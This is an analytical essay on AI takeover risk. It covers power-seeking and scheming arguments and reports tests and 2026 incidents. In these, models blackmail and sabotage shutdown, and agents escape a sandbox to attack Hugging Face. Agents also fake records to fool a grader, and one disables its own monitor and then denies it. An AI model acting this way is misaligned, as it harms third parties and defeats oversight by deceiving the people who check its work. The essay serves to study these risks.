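For example, suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, and a system values each at a random number between 0 and 1. It can accept one particular outcome for certain, or it can try to seize control. If it succeeds, it gets its favourite outcome, worth about 0.99 on average. If it fails, it gets its least favourite, worth about 0.01.

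| Chance of seizing control | Average value of trying | Share of random goals that favour trying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.89 | About 89% |
| 50% | 0.50 | About 50% |
| 10% | 0.11 | About 11% |

For most goals in this example, a takeover is the better choice if it will probably succeed, and leaving people in charge is better if it will probably fail. Instrumental convergence therefore depends on how powerful the system already is. This fits the treacherous turn, since the same system with the same goals would cooperate when weak and rebel when strong. Good security, or anything else that makes a takeover less likely to succeed, also weakens the motive for attempting one.

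The example still assumes random goals, which nobody trains a system to have. Gallow himself notes that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire.

### What do power-seeking theorems leave unproved?

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals lead to power-seeking. The best-known theorem comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In one of their examples, an agent can shut down forever or enter one of two rooms, where it can still move around. They take any set of rewards for the possible situations and rearrange them in every possible way. Shutting down leads to one situation and the rooms lead to several, so shutting down is the best choice in only a minority of the arrangements. They conclude that such agents tend to avoid being shut down, and conjecture that agents would also tend to gather resources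 at others' expense.

Turner had admitted in an earlier forum post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, that part of his original result was "a bit tautological". Thorstad raises three objections to the later theorem:

- **The theorem concerns shutdown, not takeover.** An agent could avoid being switched off and still have no wish to rule anyone. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. Fewer still want to control all of humanity.
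- **The result depends on how the situation is described.** Suppose developers replaced the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent could only count sheep. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there and never leave. If that is right, the danger is easy to fix. If it's wrong, the number of available states doesn't tell us what an agent will do.
- **Swapping rewards does not tell us how an agent got its goals.** Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but this doesn't make him likely to harm her, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random.

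The third objection is the most serious, and I think it succeeds against the theorem as a prediction about trained systems.

The theorem can still support the more modest claim that rationality alone gives an agent no reason to accept being shut down. Developers have to train agents to accept it, so the dispute returns to how well training works. Thorstad also asks for more than the risk requires. He wants proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, while the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument he examines, claims only that some misaligned systems would.

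### Can we count possible goals?

Another argument for expecting scheming, in which a system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later, is based on the number of possible goals. A schemer could have almost any goal, while an honest system must have one of relatively few acceptable goals. If possible schemers far outnumber possible honest systems, training will probably produce a schemer.

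Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never learn anything useful. Far more networks fit their training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. Counting works when networks are picked at random, which is not how training works. *Counting arguments in AI safety* states explicitly that the larger group is more likely only if we have no strong reason to expect the smaller one.

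The best answer to Belrose and Pope is that researchers can detect memorisation more easily than scheming. A network that has only memorised its training examples fails on new ones, and researchers can change their methods until it stops failing. A schemer would also do well on the new examples, because it behaves well whenever it expects people to check. Success against memorisation therefore doesn't show that training avoids scheming. But this answer shows only that scheming remains possible, not that it is likely. Carlsmith, whose report Belrose and Pope were criticising, also considers experiments the most promising source of evidence.

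Thorstad replies that the examples in the argument from training come from very simple systems. He adds that misalignment comes in degrees, and that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To see how a language model handles a badly specified goal, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave good moral reasons.

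This is good evidence that language models understand what people want, which the tomato agent did not. It is weaker evidence about what they will do, because a model can describe a rule correctly and still break it while working on a task. Researchers therefore have to test models' behavior by giving them tasks.

### Blackmail and shutdown tests

In Anthropic's best-known test, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. According to Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4, quoted by Willison, the emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. *Agentic Misalignment*, a later Anthropic study, ran tests of this kind on 16 models from several companies. Leading models used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs, VentureBeat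 reported.

In May 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. It gave them a series of basic maths problems and warned them after the third that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. It also told them to allow the shutdown. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that in 100 runs of each model, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once. Claude, Gemini and Grok models always complied when told to allow the shutdown.

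The OpenAI models had been given problems to solve, and a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing. If training had rewarded them for getting past obstacles, they might have treated the shutdown as another obstacle. These results therefore do not show that the models valued their own survival. Treating a shutdown this way would be an example of the argument from training, and it would still be a problem for anyone who needed to switch the model off.

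Critics usually object that the blackmail test was contrived. Anthropic's researchers wrote the threat, the secret and the opportunity into the story, and a model trained on fiction might have just continued the plot. The high rates therefore don't measure how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, where these conditions rarely occur together.

Anthropic examined part of this objection by sorting Claude Opus 4's runs by whether the model said it was in a test. It blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. This difference makes it less likely that the model was playing along with an obvious fiction. It also suggests that artificial tests can make a model look safer than it is. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect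 what drives its behaviour.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

Later tests depended less on a staged personal threat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI's models simulated cybersecurity tasks and recorded how often they carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. These attacks were outside what the models had permission to do. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the results:

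| Model | Runs with a completed unauthorised attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (fewer tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some runs, Astra continued after AISI had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes its reasoning identified an action as out of scope, but it took the action anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. This weakens Thorstad's reply, because the model had identified the limit before crossing it.

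The increase from one model to the next is harder to interpret because AISI counted completed attacks, so a more skilled model could score higher without being more willing to break the rules. OpenAI's standard safeguards were also switched off, and AISI acknowledged that the models might have behaved differently if they realised they were in a simulation. AISI still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. OpenAI's agents reached real outside systems in other incidents that year, so the evidence is not limited to simulations.

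In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not always report accurately what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In that article, OpenAI did not name the evaluations, and the press accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was.

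The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. The argument from training predicts this kind of conflict. If developers reward finished work more reliably than they penalise overstepping, a model can learn to overstep in order to finish. However, OpenAI had not yet identified the cause, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

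OpenAI planned to keep the same underlying model, investigate what went wrong and use further training to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This could work if the people and programs grading the model can tell what it did. If they sometimes accept a false report from the model, training will reward it for misleading them, and its next test results could improve without its behaviour getting better.

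## What do the containment failures of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got past the limits of their tests and broke into the systems of real organisations without being told to. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents found security flaws and used them to get out. Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. The published investigations describe agents that cheated, cooperated and ignored limits they had recognised, but none that planned to take power.

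### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Many tasks have no legitimate solution, because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag.

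OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found they could leave one another messages in a shared service for installing software. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used this service to send more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

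The agents did not need Hugging Face to get the flags, since they had worked out within hours how to calculate them. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their records and fail anyone who had not used the specified flaw. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. An AI classifier sorted the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

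| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were wrong about the grader and kept reward hacking long after it could bring any reward. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting their calculated answers.

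Some agents also tried experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help hundreds of other agents with theirs. One agent had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it, but the others persuaded it to go ahead.

Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. A few agents refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, objecting that it would manipulate a real person. No agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it.

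### Discovery, damage and response

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload the shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the board; agents create a new one |
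| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 13–19 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own research network and gain full control of one cluster of computers |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

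OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in and almost ten weeks after the first note. The managers who dealt with the July outage didn't know agents had been talking to one another. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

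The agents did little damage considering how much access they had. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and collected passwords for its databases and cloud accounts. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company said the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed related to the tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

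OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, isolated its test environments more strictly and paused some training. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop and say so when a task is impossible.

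The outside investigation has important gaps. OpenAI chose its scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse. The scope also ended on 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the following week, when agents took control of part of the company's own network. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Because the model had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it misled them.

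### Other companies, other settings

Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations during security tests, and later disclosed a fourth. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. In some of these tests, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, although they could reach the internet. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is fictional has misunderstood its situation rather than knowingly crossed a limit.

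Meta reported a similar error by a testing firm, which accidentally gave one of Meta's models internet access. The model broke into another company and changed its internal systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI kept finding more cases, and by 26 September it had warned over 100 outside organisations that its models might have affected them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions an Australian government website among the systems OpenAI's agents had hacked.

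In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These counts don't establish that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that also depends on how many runs each model had. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model that carried out supply-chain attacks in simulation, was no better. It also tried to manipulate people in a similar environment, according to Transformer.

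All these cases happened in security tests, but OpenAI's agents also overstepped during ordinary work. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent, which had been told not to send messages about its task, switched off alerts to the company's security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while moving a program, then told the user it had not, as Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

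In a training run on 17 October, an agent was writing a document about health and fitness when the system replaced its working memory with a summary to save space. The summary was correct, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It eventually prepared scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address, according to KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026). It never ran them, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring detected the behaviour. OpenAI suspects it was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

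Three days later, about 40 agents probed Epoch AI's website for administrators' passwords and the grading records of a mathematics test. The research company Trajectory Labs had asked them for answers to nonexistent problems and repeatedly told them never to give up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents noticed the switch and returned to the real one, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

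By late November there were complaints about consumer products too. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, said that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into its employees' apps. None of the attempts succeeded. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that one owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own.

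It's hard to tell from such reports whether the problem is growing. California claims in a lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents but had published only 27. No court has tested the claim, and an incident isn't necessarily a successful attack. Companies also looked much harder for incidents after July, so reports would have increased even if agents' behaviour had stayed the same.

### How do the incidents compare with the scenarios?

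The 2026 cases share some features with the takeover stories, but the features that would make a takeover last are mostly missing.

| Feature | In the scenarios | In the 2026 cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term aim | Agent-4 designs a successor to gather power for it | Agents pursued test results and other short-term ends | Not seen |
| Cooperation between copies | Agent-4's copies coordinate their lies | About 1,200 agents shared tools and divided up work | Seen |
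| Concealment | Models hide their aims from staff | Agents faked records to fool a grader; one denied removing its monitor | Partly seen |
| Copying itself | Sable and HXU copy themselves to outside computers | No published account of a model moving its own weights out | Not seen |
| Lasting resources | Money, factories, hidden computers | Stolen passwords and control of servers, for days | Partly seen |
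| Resisting shutdown | Systems make themselves impossible to switch off | Many agents stopped without warning and had no chance to resist | Not known |

The agents' lack of a long-term aim needs some qualification. Fooling the grader was a misaligned aim, because OpenAI wanted to know what its models could honestly do. Agents also handed unfinished work to others when their own runs were about to end, so a project could continue after the agent that started it had stopped, though these projects still concerned the test.

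If the agents secretly wanted power, they had a good opportunity to show it in July. They could move freely around a research cluster, OpenAI's usual monitors were off, and in their reasoning the agents wrote openly about cheating. The investigators found no larger plan in that reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that today's models are waiting for a chance to take over, although the investigation did not cover the most important week.

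Most of the concealment was also unlike that of Agent-4. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the records contained faked results. The cases that investigators spotted were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was always to trick the automated grader. Attempts to deceive people were rare and weak, such as giving malicious files harmless descriptions. The agents did not disguise their reasoning. OpenAI later found that its current monitors, which read this reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In *AI 2027*, researchers lose this way of monitoring the models when the models stop reasoning in English.

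The agents gained resources only temporarily because people could cancel passwords and close accounts. When Hugging Face did so, some agents waited for access to return, and one told the others that its password no longer worked. Agents came closer to acquiring money in an earlier case. Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported in December 2025 that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

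### A prediction come true, or badly run tests?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and OpenAI used the same phrase. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further and counts it as a "significant loss of control" because agents took over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI did lose control of those machines for a while, but it could still stop the agents and replace the model, so the incident was not the lasting loss of control that the takeover argument requires.

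Several facts support the view that AI systems now act outside their limits without being prompted to, and in large numbers, as the argument predicts. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in, including many that recognized it was wrong. Models from different companies acted outside their limits, and the October cases did not involve hacking tests.

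Others see the failures as cases of agents pursuing test tasks too far in badly designed settings. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had asked its agents to hack software, given many of them impossible tasks and left off safeguards it uses in its products. Trajectory Labs had told its agents never to stop. A manager at the security firm Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that instructions can't make up for weak infrastructure, a problem security teams have faced with human users for decades.

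This explains Anthropic's and Meta's cases better than OpenAI's. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Humans were also only partly responsible for stopping them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, but many had already stopped, probably because some unrelated process ended their runs. OpenAI noticed nothing for another week. California alleges that after another escape, on 20 September, OpenAI detected the problem within minutes but let the training run continue for two hours.

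The two views are largely compatible. Overpersistence seems the better explanation of what the agents wanted, but an agent can do harm, such as breaking into a company, without wanting power. For the takeover argument, the cases are strong evidence that systems will go beyond the limits set for them, but weak evidence that they have lasting aims of their own. The email scripts fit neither view well, since they were unrelated to the agent's task and served no apparent goal.

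### What evidence would help to decide?

Researchers could rerun the July tests with solvable tasks, or with an accepted way to give up. If agents then stayed within their limits, that would favour the view that bad test design caused the failures. OpenAI has done part of this. It found that adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But a low rate is not enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents, because one agent that finds a way out can tell the others.

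OpenAI is investigating whether the October cases were "benign overpersistence" or a tendency to evade monitoring in particular, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*. It could test this by giving agents programs that contain a safety monitor and other, equally inconvenient parts. If agents removed the monitor much more often than the other parts, overpersistence would be a poor explanation.

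OpenAI found that cheating by probing its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. If correcting the rewards eliminated it in new situations as well as familiar ones, the problem would look like an error that developers can fix. If agents instead learned to avoid cheating only where graders check, that would support the more worrying view.

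The most important question for a takeover is whether agents would do much greater harm if it helped them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover this, but the Hugging Face investigation did not. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations deeper access. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

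## Could a superintelligent system take over the physical world quickly?

An AI system that sought power and had escaped its developers would have to act through machines, materials and people. It probably could not take over the physical world in days or weeks, because laboratory work and manufacturing take time however good the planning is. Over several years, it might gain control if people trusted it with their factories, weapons and decisions, as they do in *AI 2027*. AI is already good at breaking into computers and persuading people, the fastest ways to get access to everything else.

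The takeover stories use four routes to power, often together:

| Route | What it takes besides intelligence | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Computers within reach, access that lasts, and a link from those computers to machines that matter | Isolated systems, backups, people who unplug things |
| Persuasion | Contact with people who have power, and their attention over time | Other advisers, identity checks, second thoughts |
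| Pathogen | A laboratory, materials, skilled hands, and time for failed attempts | Controls on suppliers, early detection, isolation |
| Robot economy | Factories, parts, energy, minerals, and permission to build | Slow construction, shortages, governments that refuse |

### Killing everyone is harder than taking control

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to refute this by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether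 it would try.

The researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. Pathogens worried the researchers more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the researchers thought a deliberate attack could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that the main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. They also found that factories could in principle make enough of certain very potent greenhouse gases to leave the Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, they call this a potential falsification of their hypothesis but admit that it is unclear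 how AI would help.

Vermeer's team decided that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed.

The agents in the containment failures of 2026 had limited versions of the second and third. None aimed to cause human extinction, and all would have stopped working if people had stopped running the data centres.

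Nuclear weapons also show how much access matters. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* reports that RAND concluded AI could not at present cause their use, because of safeguards in the command systems, but that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η Tεχνητή Nοημοσύνη να αφανίσει την ανθρωπότητα;* that nuclear systems are largely cut off from the internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, needed physical access through a USB stick. But Stuxnet did get in, so the security of an isolated system still depends on the people who have physical access to it.

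The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that RAND set too demanding a test by asking whether an AI could kill everyone, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted.

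This is a good objection to using RAND's study as evidence against loss of control. People who surrender also keep the power stations running, so an AI in control would not need to survive without humans. The Dutch example is less useful for understanding how an AI could gain control. Few people died because Germany could threaten much more force than it used. It already had an army in the Netherlands and could have bombed other cities. An AI would need a comparable threat, or people would have to hand over control willingly.

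### Access to computers and people

The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI can get into computers it was never meant to reach, but not that it can stay there for long. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within months a swarm of AI agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet, perhaps causing billions of dollars in damage. Gulf News quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, who dismisses AI doomsday arguments as science fiction that helps companies recruit. Other experts think the internet is too divided for bots to control all of it.

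The recruiting motive is weak evidence against the warning, because a company can have a selfish reason to say something true. Hijacked computers could give an AI somewhere to run and let it steal money or threaten people with power cuts. They would not give it a way to do physical work, and an attack that shut down electricity grids would also shut down the data centres the AI depended on. Cyberattack therefore looks more useful for acquiring money, information and human helpers than for seizing the physical world directly.

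An AI could also persuade people to help it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

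AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while human debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

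These effects are large for one conversation, but they faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants had also volunteered to chat, typically for 14 minutes, and had little to lose by giving up part of a £1 bonus. If an AI asked an official to hand over a power grid, the official would have much more to lose and could consult colleagues.

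On the other hand, an AI looking for accomplices would have to persuade only a small fraction of people. If it talked to a million people and one in ten thousand agreed to help, it would have a hundred helpers, and it could pay others who didn't know whom they were working for. It could also talk to the same official every day for months, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. The experiments measured single conversations between strangers, so they don't show how much influence a trusted adviser could build.

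### What the laboratory adds

The pathogen scenarios require somebody to do the laboratory work. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a system far more advanced than today's could manipulate people into running experiments for it, according to Proto Thema. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, compares the work to building Lego without instructions, since the pieces do not join up by themselves. He adds that existing controls on laboratories, materials and supply chains are serious obstacles.

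The largest public test of how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the others could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce.

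However, the group with AI had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They had planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it, but so few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions.

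The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It also tested models that are now more than a year old, and a superintelligent system could recruit experienced scientists instead of beginners. It is therefore weak evidence about the worst case, but it does give a good reason to doubt that people can quickly turn knowledge into skilled work, even with step-by-step advice available all day. Faster thinking doesn't make living cells grow faster, so a system that failed many times before succeeding would have to wait for the result of each attempt.

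### Would defences stand still?

Vitalik Buterin's main objection to *AI 2027* is that its leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He points out in *My response to AI 2027* that medicine in the scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a disease kills nearly everyone in 2030.

Buterin thinks cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Tests that showed people immediately that they were infected could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would reduce spread 18-fold. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity, so the measures would bring that number below one and outbreaks would shrink. Machines that continually looked for unfamiliar viruses would make a secret release harder. Buterin does not expect people to come through such a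 war unharmed, but he argues that a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

The 18-fold figure holds only if almost everyone has the protection. If the measures covered only half the places where people infect one another, each person with measles would still infect about eight others. Buterin's case therefore depends on people being able to install the measures nearly everywhere.

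He expects computer security to favour defenders eventually. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws, but once software developers had the same tool, they could remove the flaws before release. He admits that most security experts are less optimistic. He also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. But writing secure new code would not replace the old code that already runs power stations and hospitals.

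He proposes countering persuasion by giving everyone an AI that works only for them and checks what they are told. Politicians, officials and programmers matter most, so protecting them first might be enough. People in the persuasion experiments were poor at recognising false claims, which supports the need for such a tool. None of them had one, so the experiments don't show whether it would help.

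People would have to build and deploy these defenses before the attack. Buterin concedes that many of his measures would be unrealistic in today's world on a short timescale. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings. However, the race ending of *AI 2027* has no independent second-strongest AI by then, so America and China would probably ask Consensus-1 to install the filters.

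Buterin recognises that his defences require local security forces that the leading AI doesn't control, an AI that can't disable every defence at once, and a public that still wants to defend itself. He says defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. His objection is therefore stronger against the claim that superintelligence leads to takeover whatever people do than against the story in *AI 2027*, where people give up their independent defences first.

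A system that tried to take over within weeks would have to rely on existing computers and human helpers, because it would have no time to build factories. If it took several years, it could use a robot economy, but defenders would have those years too. It would still have the advantage of preparing in secret, while defenders may not know they need to hurry.

### Robots that build robots

To do without people, an AI would have to replace them in mines, factories and power stations. Nate Soares thinks the turning point would come when robots could build the infrastructure that produces more robots. In Proto Thema, he describes this as a new mechanical form of life. Researchers at Forethought call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases. First AI directs human workers,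 then machines reproduce themselves without people, and finally they manufacture things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for physical output that doubles every week.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates a slower rate of about one doubling a year in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to estimate how long the economy's factories and machines would take to duplicate themselves if labour were free. The person who shared Fin Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was.

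Estimates based on present-day factories are more cautious. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They then consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand became almost unlimited. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision gears called reducers, because the world's supply in 2026 was enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

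| Humanoid robots made per year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's view |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if the supply of reducers expands aggressively |
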